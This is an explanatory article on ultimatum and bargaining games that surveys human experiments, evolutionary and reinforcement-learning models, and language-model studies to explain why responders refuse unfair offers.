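# Why learning agents and language models refuse unfair offers in ultimatum and bargaining games

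## The ultimatum game and the possible reasons for a refusal

The ultimatum game is a two-player bargaining game that economists use to study fairness and punishment. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder accepts, each player takes the suggested share, and if not, neither gets anything. The game then ends without further bargaining. Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first experiments in 1982, and researchers have since run the game with students, farmers and villagers in dozens of countries.

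A responder who refuses a positive offer gives up money, and people often do this. Some artificial agents do it too, including simple strategies that evolve in computer simulations, programs that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward, and large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, when a researcher describes the game to them in words. The causes may differ, since a simulated strategy cannot get angry and a language model cannot spend the money it is offered.

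### The prediction for selfish players

If both players care only about their own money, backward induction solves the game by starting from the last move and working back to the first. Suppose the proposer can divide $10 only in whole dollars. The responder, who moves last, gets the offered amount by accepting and nothing by refusing, and so accepts any offer of $1 or more. At an offer of zero, the responder gets nothing either way. The proposer can foresee this and has no reason to offer more than $1.

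Game theorists call such a solution a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which every choice is optimal at the point where the player makes it, so nobody relies on an empty threat. The whole-dollar game has two. In one, the responder would accept zero, so the proposer offers zero. In the other, the responder would refuse zero, so the proposer offers $1. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), point out that if the sum is perfectly divisible, only the offer of zero survives, because the proposer could undercut any positive offer with a smaller one that the responder would still accept. In all these equilibria, the responder gets little or nothing and never refuses a positive amount.

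A fair split can still meet the weaker standard of a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could gain by changing strategy while the other's stays the same. Suppose the proposer offers $5, and the responder's strategy is to accept $5 or more and refuse anything less. A proposer who lowered the offer to $4 would get nothing instead of $5, and one who raised it to $6 would keep only $4. The responder already gets $5 and would not get more by being willing to accept less. Neither can gain, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It fails the stricter test because that test also covers offers the proposer never makes, and a selfish responder who was offered $4 would take it rather than get nothing.

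The same reasoning applies to amounts other than $5. A responder with a fixed policy of refusing anything below $9 would support a $9 share just as well. The policy costs the responder nothing as long as proposers believe it, because the responder loses money only when refusing a lower offer.

### How people play

*Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40% of the sum on average, and responders refused 16% of offers. A later meta-analysis, *Social preferences across different populations*, covers 96 results from 29 countries and includes only a standard form of the game, with anonymous strangers, real money and no competition. It estimates the mean offer at 42.6% (95% confidence interval 40.9% to 44.3%). In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt tabulate, 71% of offers were between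 40% and 50% of the sum, and fewer than 4% were below 20%.

The overall refusal rate of 16% understates how readily people refuse low offers, because proposers make so few of them. Most responders turn down offers of 20% or less, and refusals are still common at offers approaching 30%. Refusal rates also differ between societies. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a textbook chapter, compares Kenyan farmers with US university students. Almost half of the farmers refused an offer of 30%, and nobody in either group accepted an offer of zero.

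Proposers may offer 40% out of kindness or out of fear of refusal. Economists separate the two motives with the dictator game, in which the second player cannot refuse. The estimated mean gift in that game is 30.6%, according to *Social preferences across different populations*, about 12 percentage points below the ultimatum offer. Fear of refusal therefore accounts for a good part of a typical human offer, though its share varies by place. For the most economically developed country in the sample, the predicted offers are 38% in the ultimatum game and 21% in the dictator game. For the least developed, they are 42% and 36%, a gap too small to be statistically significant.

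Refusals become rarer when the stakes are high, but it takes a lot of money. Fehr and Schmidt cite an Indonesian experiment in which subjects divided a sum worth three months of their income, and 57% of offers were still between 40% and 50% of it. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) describes in detail the experiment with the largest stakes, which Steffen Andersen and colleagues ran in villages in Northeast India. Its 916 participants played for sums between 20 and 20,000 rupees, or roughly 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages. As the sum grew, proposers offered a smaller share of it and responders became less likely to refuse low offers.

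Cooper and Dutcher (2011), in *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games*, combined data from seven papers in which subjects played repeatedly against changing partners. With experience, responders accepted high offers more often and refused low offers more often. This counts against the view that human refusals are beginners' mistakes, because experience should make such mistakes less common.

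Researchers usually summarise a responder's behaviour with an acceptance threshold, the smallest share the responder will accept. This is also called the minimum acceptable offer and is written as q in models. Experimenters can infer thresholds from responses to real offers, or they can use the strategy method, in which responders commit to an answer for every possible offer before they see the actual one. Oosterbeek and colleagues found responders less willing to accept under the strategy method, so thresholds from the two designs are not directly comparable.

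### Refusal as a dislike of inequality

Fehr and Schmidt keep the assumption that players are rational and change what some of them want. Their players may have inequity aversion, a preference that counts a gap between one's own payoff and another's as a loss. With two players, the utility of player i, who receives x_i while the other receives x_j, is

U_i = x_i − α_i · max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β_i · max(x_i − x_j, 0)

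The parameter α measures how much a player dislikes having less than others, and β how much the player dislikes having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no larger than α, but they set no upper limit on α. A player with α = 4 would give up a dollar to take $1.25 away from somebody richer.

The refusal point follows in a few lines. Set the whole sum to 1 and let the proposer offer a share s below one half. If the responder accepts, the proposer has 1 − s and the responder has s, so the responder is behind by 1 − 2s. Acceptance is then worth s − α(1 − 2s). A refusal leaves both with nothing, which is perfectly equal and worth zero. The responder accepts when

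s − α(1 − 2s) ≥ 0, which rearranges to s ≥ α/(1 + 2α)

The threshold is 25% of the sum when α = 0.5 and 33% when α = 1. It keeps rising with α but never reaches one half. On a $10 sum, a responder with α = 1 values an offer of $3 at 3 − (7 − 3) = −1 and refuses it, but values $4 at 4 − (6 − 4) = 2 and accepts. The responder always accepts one half or more because β is below 1, so their dislike of being ahead never outweighs the money they would lose by refusing.

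This responder's threat to refuse is now credible. Once the $3 offer is made, refusing it is the responder's best choice, so the refusal is part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium of a game with different utilities. A proposer who knows the responder's α, and whose own β is below one half, offers exactly the threshold. A proposer who does not know α has to weigh keeping a larger share against the risk of getting nothing.

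The account is weak because α can take whatever value fits. Solving the formula for α gives α = q/(1 − 2q), so every threshold below one half corresponds to some α. A threshold of 30% gives α = 0.75 whether it came from a sense of injustice, a habit or a coin toss. Support therefore has to come from other games. Fehr and Schmidt analyse one with a single proposer and several responders, in which one responder, drawn at random from those who accept, receives the share. If somebody else is going to accept anyway, a refusal cannot prevent inequality, so even a strongly inequity-averse responder may as well accept. When Güth, Nadège Marchand and Jean-Louis Rullière ran this game, the average threshold fell well below 5% by the fifth round, and 71% of responders set theirs at exactly zero. The sample was small, but thresholds would not have fallen so easily if responders had a fixed habit of refusing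 low offers.

As Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge, the utility function also does not explicitly include intentions. A responder who does not mind unequal payoffs may still refuse an offer in order to retaliate against a greedy proposer. Cooper and Dutcher found that this kind of reciprocity fitted their data better than a fixed preference for equal shares.

### When a refusal buys a counteroffer

In alternating-offers bargaining, a player who refuses an offer may make a counteroffer, so self-interest alone can explain a refusal, and turning down a low offer is not by itself evidence of a concern for fairness. Refusing does delay the payoff, and each player values a dollar that arrives one round later at only γ dollars now, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Suppose the sum is $10, γ is 0.9, and the responder may make a single counteroffer before the game ends. That counteroffer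 is itself an ultimatum, so the responder can expect to keep nearly all of the $10 one round later, which is worth about $9 now, and will refuse much less than $9 today. For bargaining without a limit on rounds, Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1982 that two selfish players with the same γ agree at once. The first proposer keeps 1/(1 + γ) of the sum and the responder gets γ/(1 + γ), which equals the value of waiting a round to become the proposer. At γ = 0.9 the responder's share is about 47%, so a purely selfish responder would refuse 40% here but accept 1% in the ultimatum game.

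### Why an artificial agent might refuse

When the responder can't make a counteroffer, a refusal must have another explanation. For artificial agents there are five main candidates, and each implies a prediction that an experimenter can test.

Refusing a low offer can benefit a responder if it leads others to offer more later. The responder may gain a reputation for toughness, meaning that other players expect it to refuse low offers because of its past behaviour. In the evolutionary model of Martin Nowak, Karen Page and Karl Sigmund, proposers can find out what a responder has accepted before, and responders who accept little are offered little. A program that learns from reward over repeated rounds against the same opponent could come to refuse for a similar reason, though this would depend on the opponent's memory rather than a public record. If reputation explains refusals, then when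 proposers cannot see or remember responders' past behaviour, the lowest offer they accept should fall towards zero.

Refusals may instead survive because they are errors that lose the responder little. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, give an example with €10. A responder who refuses €1 loses €1. A proposer who offers €1 to someone who would have taken €2, and is refused, loses the €8 he could have kept. Selection removes mistakes more slowly when less is lost, so occasional refusals persist, and proposers do better to offer somewhat more to allow for them. But a lower threshold for acceptance still always earns at least as much as a higher one, so thresholds should be most common at zero and become steadily rarer above it. In the eight studies of people that Akdeniz and van Veelen pooled, however, fewer thresholds lay below 25% of the sum than between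 25% and 50%. This is evidence against such errors as the explanation for people's refusals, though they may well explain refusals in a simulated population whose programmer sets the rate of error.

A designer can also put a fairness term into the reward, for instance by subtracting α times the payoff gap whenever the agent is behind. An agent that maximises this reward should refuse low offers even in a single anonymous game, where refusing brings no later gain. The smallest share it accepts should be α/(1 + 2α), so at α = 0 it should stop refusing positive offers.

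Language models may refuse unfair offers because they imitate people. They learn from text that people wrote, a good deal of it about fairness and some of it about the ultimatum game itself. A faithful imitator should have a refusal threshold near 20% to 30%, as people do, and should accept low shares more often when the stakes are enormous. The evidence from offers is mixed. Polachek and colleagues gave ten models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.1, the instructions from the Indian experiment and had them play the proposer. Several offered more than the villagers had, which the researchers attributed to the emphasis on fairness in internet text. Yet only five of the ten consistently offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, and only one steadily lowered its offered share as the sum grew. If the models are imitating people, they do so loosely. These results also cover only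 offers, so a model's threshold as a responder has to be measured separately.

The prompt alone may explain the refusals. An experimenter can tell a model to be fair, to maximise its earnings, or to answer as a person with stated traits (a persona prompt), and the model may refuse offers mainly because of that instruction. If so, refusals should change when the wording changes but the payoffs stay the same. Wording does affect offers. When Polachek and colleagues added one sentence telling ten models to imitate human behaviour, seven became more generous. Most of those seven had already been offering more than people do, so the instruction tended to move their offers further from human ones.

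## Evolution when proposers know what a responder has accepted

Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000), in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, worked out how a reputation for toughness could raise thresholds in an evolving population. Each player in their model follows a fixed strategy, without reasoning about the game or resenting a bad offer. Strategies that earn more become more common, either because successful players have more offspring or because others copy them. The researchers first analysed a simplified game with two possible offers and then simulated the full one.

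### Two offers and three strategies

The sum is 1, and a proposer can offer either a low share l or a high share h, both below one half. Each player is equally likely to be proposer or responder, so a strategy consists of an offer and an acceptance threshold. G1, written (l, l), offers the low share and accepts anything. G2, or (h, l), offers the high share but would accept the low one. G3, or (h, h), offers the high share and refuses the low one. A fourth strategy, (l, h), offers the low share but refuses it as a responder. It never earns more than G1 and sometimes earns less, so selection removes it and the analysis can leave it out.

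The table gives the row player's earnings from playing the column player once in each role, with l = 0.1 and h = 0.4.

| | against G1 | against G2 | against G3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 (l, l) | 1 | 1 − l + h = 1.3 | h = 0.4 |
| G2 (h, l) | 1 − h + l = 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| G3 (h, h) | 1 − h = 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

When G1 meets G3, for example, G1 offers 0.1 and G3 refuses, so G1 earns nothing as proposer. As responder, G1 then accepts G3's offer of 0.4.

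Nowak and colleagues use the replicator equation to turn these earnings into population changes. Under this rule, a strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average:

dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f̄)

Here x_i is the share of players using strategy i, f_i is their average payoff, and f̄ is the average payoff across the whole population.

If the population contains only G1 and G3, the winner depends on the starting shares. Let x1 be G1's share. A G1 player earns x1 + 0.4(1 − x1) on average and a G3 player earns 0.6x1 + (1 − x1), and the two are equal at x1 = 0.6. G1 takes over if its starting share is above 60%, and G3 takes over if G1's share is below 60%, so G3 wins from a wider range of starting points.

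But G3 cannot keep this advantage. Once everyone plays G3, every offer is high. A mutant playing G2 would accept a low offer but never receives one, so it earns the same as its neighbours. Selection therefore favours neither strategy, and G2's share drifts by chance. If mutation occasionally produces a low proposer, G2 players accept its offer of 0.1 while G3 players refuse it, which gives G2 a slight edge.

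A lone G1 player earns 1.3 against each G2 and 0.4 against each G3, while the players around it earn about 1. It does better than they do once G3's share falls below (h − l)/(1 − l), which is one third here, and drift eventually brings the share that low. G1 also earns more than G2 in every mixture of the two. Nowak and colleagues conclude that any starting mixture of the three strategies ends up all G1, the strategy that makes low offers and accepts every offer.

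### Adding information about soft responders

Suppose now that a high proposer sometimes discovers that a responder would accept the low share, and then offers less. Nowak and colleagues represent this with one number, a, the average amount by which high proposers lower their offers to such responders. If they found out one time in six, and then offered 0.1 instead of 0.4, a would be 0.3/6 = 0.05. With that value the earnings become:

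| | against G1 | against G2 | against G3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 (l, l) | 1 | 1 − l + h − a = 1.25 | h − a = 0.35 |
| G2 (h, l) | 1 − h + l + a = 0.75 | 1 | 1 − a = 0.95 |
| G3 (h, h) | 1 − h + a = 0.65 | 1 + a = 1.05 | 1 |

G3 now earns 0.05 more than G2 against either a G2 or a G3 opponent, so it leads by that amount, a, in any mix of the two. A G2 mutant among G3 players no longer drifts. Proposers sometimes learn that it accepts 0.1, which lowers the average offer it receives from 0.40 to 0.35, so selection removes it before G1 can take advantage of it.

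The boundary between G1 and G3 moves as well. It lies where the two strategies earn the same:

x1 + (h − a)(1 − x1) = (1 − h + a)x1 + (1 − x1)

Collecting the terms in x1 on the left and those in 1 − x1 on the right gives

(h − a)x1 = (1 − h + a)(1 − x1)

Since h − a and 1 − h + a add up to 1, the solution is x1 = 1 − h + a. With the numbers above, the boundary is 0.65 instead of 0.60. A population that starts with 62% G1 and 38% G3 therefore ends up all G3, whereas without information it would end up all G1.

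This shift is too small to explain the change in the long-run outcome. If a were only 0.01, the boundary would move from 60% to 61%. G3 already had the larger side of the boundary when a was zero, but it lost because it had no advantage over G2, which could therefore replace it. A positive a changes the outcome because G3 now beats G2. Nowak and colleagues add that random disturbances, such as mutations, should then favour G3 in the long run, since it takes a smaller disturbance to move a population from G1 to G3 than to move it back. With a boundary at 65%, random changes must convert 35% of an all-G1 population to G3, but 65% of an all-G3 population to G1. In a large population either event could take an extremely long time.

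They describe the effect of even a very small a as drastic, but this needs some qualification because G2 still gains l, or 0.1, each time it meets a low proposer. The bottom two rows of the table show that G3 earns more than G2 only while G1's share is below a/(a + l), which is one third when a is 0.05 but about 9% when a is 0.01. The replicator equation also leaves out chance, which in a small population can outweigh a tiny difference in earnings.

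At the other extreme, high proposers always recognise a soft responder and offer only 0.1, so a reaches h − l, or 0.3. Among soft responders, G1 and G2 then make the same offers and earn the same, so the population drifts between them. G3 can invade once G2's share passes l/h, here one quarter, and it eventually takes over the whole population, so full information reverses the original result.

In *Reward and Punishment in Minigames*, Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak (2001) separate two kinds of information about responders. They treat a refusal as a punishment, which in their example costs the responder 0.1 and the proposer 0.9. With probability μ, a high proposer learns that a responder is soft and offers low. With probability ν, a low proposer learns that a responder is tough and offers high. Any positive μ protects G3 and makes the fair outcome stable, because soft responders risk being found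 out. A small ν without μ does not make it stable, because when everyone already offers the high share, there are no low proposers left to deter. Tough and soft responders then earn the same, and drift sets in again.

Sigmund and colleagues also analysed a game in which players reward generosity instead of punishing a lack of it. One player can send a gift, and the recipient can return part of it. Reputation had a less stable effect in this game. Strategies replaced one another unpredictably, and no fair outcome lasted.

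### Simulating the full range of offers

In the simulation, each of 100 players has a strategy made up of two numbers between 0 and 1, the offer p and the acceptance threshold q. In each generation, a player takes each role about 50 times, with partners drawn at random. Players then leave offspring in proportion to their total earnings. A child inherits its parent's p and q, each changed by a random amount of at most 0.005 in either direction.

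Whenever a responder accepts an offer, a fraction w of the players learns the amount. A proposer normally offers p, but if they know that this responder has accepted less, they offer the lowest amount they know the responder has accepted. With probability 0.1, the proposer instead tests the responder by subtracting a random amount of up to 0.1 from p. Without these tests, a population in which everyone offered the same amount would never find out who would accept less.

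Accepting a low offer now can bring lower offers later. Suppose most players offer 0.40 and a responder receives a test offer of 0.32. Refusing it forfeits 0.32 once. Accepting it means that every informed proposer the responder meets later will offer 0.32 instead of 0.40, a loss of 0.08 each time. Refusing is better if the responder will meet more than four informed proposers, since 4 × 0.08 = 0.32. With 49 games left as responder, that requires w to be a little over 8%, assuming the responder has no other low acceptance on record.

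When w was zero, average offers and thresholds both settled just above zero, because mutation keeps producing responders with different thresholds, and the best offer to such a mixed population is slightly positive. As w rose, both averages climbed towards one half, with q a little below p. Nowak and colleagues averaged over 100,000 generations. They also found fairer outcomes when players had more rounds per generation, which fits the trade-off above, since a responder then has more games in which to recover what it lost by refusing.

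Responders rarely refuse here, even though their thresholds are high. Since q settles just below p, they accept most ordinary offers and refuse mainly when proposers test offers below the threshold. Offers still depend on responders' willingness to refuse, so counting only refusals would understate its effect.

Rivalry cannot explain the high thresholds. Because reproduction depends on earnings relative to everyone else's, a player might refuse an offer to keep a competitor from getting ahead. Accepting a share s of the sum raises the responder's earnings by s and the average earnings in a population of N players by 1/N. The responder's earnings therefore fall relative to the average only if s is below 1/N, which is 1% of the sum in a population of 100. Nowak and colleagues, who take this calculation from Steffen Huck and Jörg Oechssler, conclude that rivalry matters only in very small groups.

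They also predict that when proposers don't know what a responder has accepted, trial-and-error learning, imitation and inheritance should all lead to low offers and low demands. This goes beyond their simulation, in which strategies change only through reproduction and small mutations. A learning agent explores and updates by different rules, so the simulation doesn't show whether it would reach the same outcome.

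### Why the climb stops at one half

The simulation allows only strategies with p + q ≤ 1, so a player must keep at least as much when proposing (1 − p) as they demand when responding (q). Nowak and colleagues justify this rule by assuming that players do not regard proposing as the worse role.

This rule strongly affects the result. A proposer who knows a responder's threshold exactly does best to meet any demand short of the whole sum, as with the responder who refuses anything below $9 out of $10, so responders who insist on more earn more. Nowak and colleagues acknowledge in a note that, without the rule, perfect knowledge drives the population towards strategies that offer and demand almost everything.

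Under the researchers' restriction on strategies, the offer p and the acceptance threshold q cannot both exceed one half, so if thresholds rise and offers keep up with them, both can rise no further than an even split. In the model, information lifts thresholds above zero, but when information is plentiful, the restriction stops them at 50%, and neither effect involves a preference for equal shares.

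Debove, Baumard and André drew attention to the restriction in their review, *Models of the evolution of fairness in the ultimatum game*, which sorts 36 models into six families and rebuilds five of them as simulations. They replicated this model with 20 runs under the rule and 20 without it. Akdeniz and van Veelen also drop the rule in their revised version, and likewise find that responders have the advantage when proposers fully know their thresholds.

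The way information spreads also matters. Reports of accepted deals are always true, and a player's strategy never changes within a generation, so one accepted low offer is reliable evidence of what the responder will accept in every later game. Proposers also offer the full p to a responder they know nothing about, as if that responder might refuse less. If they began with a low offer to every stranger, a responder would have to refuse repeatedly to establish a reputation, and would lose more payoff by doing so.

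### Experiments with visible records

Fehr and Fischbacher, in *The nature of human altruism* (2003), report an experiment that comes close to adding and removing the information proposers have in the model. Subjects divided 10 money units in each of ten games, and every proposer met a new responder each time. In one condition, proposers could see how the current responder had behaved in earlier games, and in the other they could not. All subjects took part in both conditions, some starting with visible records and others without. In every game, responders stated the smallest amount they would accept.

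Among subjects who began without records, the average threshold was about 3 units. It rose to more than 4 as soon as records became visible, and proposers had to raise their offers. Among subjects who began with visible records, thresholds fell immediately when the records disappeared. Of 94 responders, 82% had a higher average threshold when proposers could see their history, and the rest kept theirs roughly constant. Experience with the game cannot explain this pattern, because whether thresholds rose or fell depended on which condition came first.

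The result is evidence for the incentive in the model, but not for the evolutionary process. People raised their thresholds within a single game, before they could have learned that this would earn them more, presumably because they foresaw the benefit. The experimenters also supplied an accurate record free of charge. Fehr and Fischbacher point out that human reputations usually depend on language, which people can use to lie. It is therefore unclear what keeps reputations accurate outside the laboratory.

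A responder who refuses can also teach proposers in general to offer more, even without building a personal record. Abbink, Sadrieh and Zamir (2002), in *Fairness, Public Good, and Emotional Aspects of Punishment Behavior*, ran a simplified ultimatum game over eight rounds. They told proposers about responders' reactions in one treatment and hid them in the other. Responders refused more often when proposers would find out. Abbink and colleagues interpret the extra refusals as a contribution to a group reputation for toughness, which benefits all responders although only the one who refuses gives up money. The refusal rate later fell to that of the treatment with hidden reactions, which was still high.

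Fehr and Fischbacher found evidence that such lessons work. Proposers in an experiment met a different responder in each of ten rounds, and those who had just been refused raised their next offer by 7% of the sum. In Nowak and colleagues' model, by contrast, a proposer's p is fixed for life, and the responder who refuses gets the benefit of refusing.

Güney and Newell (2013), in *Fairness overrides reputation*, obtained a result that seems to conflict with this. Their proposers chose between two divisions of 10 units, one of which was always 8 for the proposer and 2 for the responder. In a one-shot, anonymous version with 50 students, 60% of responders refused this division when the proposer could have chosen 5/5. In a repeated version with 96 responders, each responder played two rounds with one partner and two with another, and everyone heard the pair's decisions before partners changed.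 The refusal rate was then 52%, not significantly different from 60%, so the chance to build a reputation apparently made no difference.

The results of the two experiments can be reconciled. A responder whose threshold rises from 3 to 4 units, as the average did in Fehr and Fischbacher's experiment, refuses an offer of 2 before and after the rise, and Güney and Newell's only low offer was too low to detect such a change. Many of their responders also already refused that offer because they resented a proposer who had passed over an equal split, which left less room for reputation to increase refusals.

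Reputation did seem to matter when that resentment was absent. In one game, the proposer had no choice because both options were the same 8/2 division. Refusals rose from 14% in the one-shot version to 49% in the repeated one. In the first round with each new partner, 74% and 62% of responders refused, compared with 42% and 17% in the second round. This pattern fits responders trying to influence later offers, although each of these four percentages is based on only 24 people. The design also combines a public record with repeated play against the same partner, so either could have caused the increase. Repeated play may be enough, since *Simultaneous but independent ultimatum game* cites a 1999 experiment by Slembeck in which fixed partners produced more refusals.

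Visible records account for only part of human refusals. In Fehr and Fischbacher's experiment, the average threshold was about 3 units out of 10 even when proposers could learn nothing about the responder, whereas in the simulation thresholds fell almost to zero without such information. Nowak and colleagues mention a possible explanation, that people are used to repeated dealings and do not fully grasp that a laboratory game happens only once. Fehr and Fischbacher reply that the same responders changed their thresholds at once when records appeared or disappeared, so they evidently understood when their reputation was at stake.

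That reply is convincing against simple confusion, but less so against the idea that concern for reputation once gave people a general dislike of low offers, which they now feel even when nobody will find out. These experiments cannot show whether the dislike began this way, because every participant has had years of dealings that other people did find out about.

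## Refusals that persist because they cost little

In Nowak and colleagues' simulation, thresholds fell almost to zero when proposers knew nothing about responders. In other models, thresholds stay higher without that information because players make errors that cost the two sides different amounts. As in the €10 example, a responder who refuses a low offer loses much less than the proposer can lose. If players abandon a strategy faster when it loses them more, proposers stop making low offers long before responders stop refusing them.

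A high threshold costs the responder even less when low offers are rare, because the responder loses money only by refusing one. If half of all proposers offer $1, a responder who refuses such offers loses 50 cents a game on average. If one proposer in a hundred does so, the average loss is one cent. So when proposers quickly learn to offer more, responders get little of the experience that would teach them to accept low offers.

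### Noise in two evolving populations

Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, modelled an infinitely large population of proposers and another of responders. The sum is 40 units. Each proposer has a fixed offer between 1 and 40, and each responder has a threshold in the same range. The replicator equation governs both populations, with an added term for noise. For proposers it reads

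dx_i/dt = (1 − δ_P) x_i (f_i − f̄) + δ_P (1/40 − x_i)

Here x_i is the share of proposers who offer i, f_i is their average payoff and f̄ is the average across all proposers. The first term is ordinary selection. In the second, δ_P is the fraction of proposers who confuse the game with another while learning and so pick up an arbitrary offer. This pulls the share of every offer towards 1/40. Responders follow the same equation with their own noise level, δ_R.

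Gale and colleagues started with all offers and thresholds equally common and ran the equations until nothing changed. By then almost all proposers were making the same offer. The table gives that offer in units out of 40.

| | δ_R = 0.1 | δ_R = 0.01 | δ_R = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ_P = 0.1 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| δ_P = 0.01 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| δ_P = 0.001 | 9 | 9 | 7 |

When proposers and responders are equally noisy, the offer is 7, or 17.5% of the sum, whether the noise is large or small. If responders are ten times as noisy as proposers, the offer is 9, or 22.5%. The offer falls to the minimum of 1 only when responders are much less noisy than proposers.

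Refusals are extremely rare in these outcomes. When proposers offer 9, responders' thresholds are spread between 1 and 9, with almost none higher, so responders accept nearly every offer. A few tough responders are enough to keep offers high. A proposer who cuts an offer from 9 to 8 keeps 32 units instead of 31 when it is accepted, but earns less on average if more than 1 in 32 responders refuse 8. Even a cut from 9 to 1 lowers average earnings if more than about a fifth of responders refuse.

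Responders might be noisier because people pay less attention when less is at stake. To represent this, Gale and colleagues let each population's noise depend on λ, the gap between the expected payoffs of its best and worst strategies:

δ = αβ/(α + λ)

Noise is at its maximum, β, when the choice makes no difference, and α sets how quickly noise falls as the stakes rise. In all 16 combinations tested, with α from 0.01 to 10 and β from 0.001 to 1, proposers settled on 9 and responders ended up 2 to 3.5 times as noisy as proposers.

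The final offer also depends on where players start. When every responder began by accepting anything, offers stayed at the minimum, but when offers and thresholds both began at 20% of the sum or more, the final offer was 9 or 10. Gale and colleagues expect real players to start high because they bring habits from everyday bargaining, where power is more evenly shared. They also ask readers not to focus on the model's figure of about 20%. The final offer is lower if noisy responders favour thresholds near zero.

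A smaller version of the game shows the mechanism. The sum is 4, and the proposer offers either 2, which responders always accept, or 1, which they may refuse. Let x be the share of proposers who offer 2, and y the share of responders who would accept 1. Without noise,

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − 3y)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − x)

An offer of 2 earns the proposer 2, and an offer of 1 earns 3y on average, where y is the share of responders who accept it, so even splits spread as long as y is below two thirds. Selection always moves responders towards acceptance, but the factor (1 − x), the share of proposers who make low offers, slows that movement almost to a stop as those offers disappear. Noise among responders pulls y back towards one half, where even splits still earn more. Gale and colleagues prove that, when all noise is very small, even splits can last if responders are more than about 5.8 times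 as noisy as proposers. When responders are ten times as noisy, y settles near 0.53, so almost half of them would refuse a low offer if they received one.

In the two-offer game of Nowak and colleagues, drift eventually produced enough tolerant responders for low offers to return. Here, noise keeps adding tough responders, but not always enough to stop low offers from taking over. If an accepted low offer earned the proposer 5 instead of 3, a proposer facing a half-tolerant population would average 2.5 from low offers and 2 from high ones, and low offers would take over regardless of the ratio of noise levels.

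### Learners that repeat what has paid

The same imbalance arises when individuals learn from their own rewards. In the model of Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, each player keeps a number, called a propensity, for every strategy. After using strategy k, the player adds the payoff to that strategy's propensity and leaves the others alone:

r_k(t + 1) = r_k(t) + payoff

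The players divide 10 units. The proposer demands between 1 and 9 for themselves, and the responder's strategy is the largest demand they will accept. Each player has a propensity r_k for each strategy k, and these propensities add up to 10 at the start. The chance that a player chooses k in the next round is r_k divided by the sum of that player's propensities.

Suppose all nine strategies begin with the same propensity, 10/9, and so with a probability of 11%. A proposer who successfully demands 6 adds 6 to the propensity for that demand, which raises the chance of repeating it to 44%. A responder whose limit, the largest demand it will accept, is 9 earns only 1 by accepting a demand of 9, so the chance of using that limit again rises to 19%. A responder who refuses earns nothing and its propensities stay the same, so refusing does not directly become less likely. Good offers can even reinforce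 a strict limit, because a responder whose limit is 6 and who accepts a demand of 5 adds 5 to the propensity for that limit, although a more tolerant responder would have earned the same.

Roth and Erev compared variants of this rule. In one, players permanently drop any strategy whose probability falls below 1%. In another, 5% of each payoff goes to neighbouring strategies, which keeps players experimenting. A further variant adds forgetting to this experimentation by shrinking every propensity by 0.1% per round, so that recent rewards keep their influence. They ran 100 simulations of 100,000 rounds from random starting points. With the 1% cutoff, the most common demand was 9, the selfish prediction, in only 5 simulations. With experimentation and forgetting, it was 8 in 80 simulations and 9 in another 12. When they continued five simulations with forgetting to a million rounds, all five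 reached a demand of 9.

The learners' final behaviour depends on how they remember, but the variants behave much alike for the first several thousand rounds. Roth and Erev argue that this intermediate period matters more for experiments, because people never play a million rounds. An artificial agent might, so a fair-looking outcome after a short training run could mean only that the agent hasn't finished learning. If refusals persist because responders lose little by them, they should fade when an experimenter keeps presenting low offers, because every refusal would then reduce the responder's payoff.

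Roth and Erev checked their model against an earlier experiment in which people in Israel, Japan, Slovenia and the United States played ten rounds with changing partners. In the first round, the most common demand in all four countries was half the sum. By the tenth, the most common demands were 60% in Israel, 55% and 60% in Japan, and still 50% in Slovenia and the United States. Simulations that started from people's choices in the first two rounds diverged in a similar way. The most common demand typically rose from 5 to 6 out of 10 by the fourth round in the Israeli simulations, but had not changed after 1,000 rounds in the typical Slovenian one. This supports the learning rule as an explanation of how behaviour changed, but it doesn't explain why people began with fair offers and high thresholds, because Roth and Erev took those from the data.

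The model also correctly distinguishes the ultimatum game from games in which players soon learn to play selfishly. In the "best shot" game, two players contribute in turn to a shared good, and only the larger contribution counts. At the selfish equilibrium, the first player contributes nothing and earns $3.70, while the second pays for the good and earns $0.42. In the simulations where players knew each other's payoffs, about 80% of first players contributed nothing by round ten, close to what people did.

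Second players in this game also learn slowly, for the same reason as responders, but they cannot hold the first player to a fair outcome. A first player who pays for the good earns only $0.42, so contributing nothing is better even if the second player pays as little as 12% of the time. In the ultimatum game, by contrast, the proposer can make a generous offer and still keep half the sum. Refusals that cost little therefore change the other player's behaviour only when that player has a reasonably profitable way to avoid them.

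### Weak selection in a finite population

In *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game*, Rand, Tarnita and colleagues put the randomness into reproduction. Each of 100 players has an offer p and a threshold q, plays everyone else once in each role, and earns an average payoff π. At every step, one player chosen at random dies, and a player chosen with probability proportional to exp(wπ) reproduces, where w is the intensity of selection. When w is 0.1, a player who earns 1.0 is only 1% more likely to reproduce than one who earns 0.9, but when w is 10, the first player is 2.7 times as likely. With probability u, the offspring is a mutant whose p and q are random numbers between 0 and 1.

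Strong selection brought average offers and thresholds close to zero, and very weak selection left both near one half. In between, Rand and colleagues found many combinations of selection strength (w) and mutation rate (u) that gave average offers of 30% to 50% and average thresholds of 20% to 35%, the ranges they take from experiments with people. When mutation was more frequent, stronger selection could produce the same averages.

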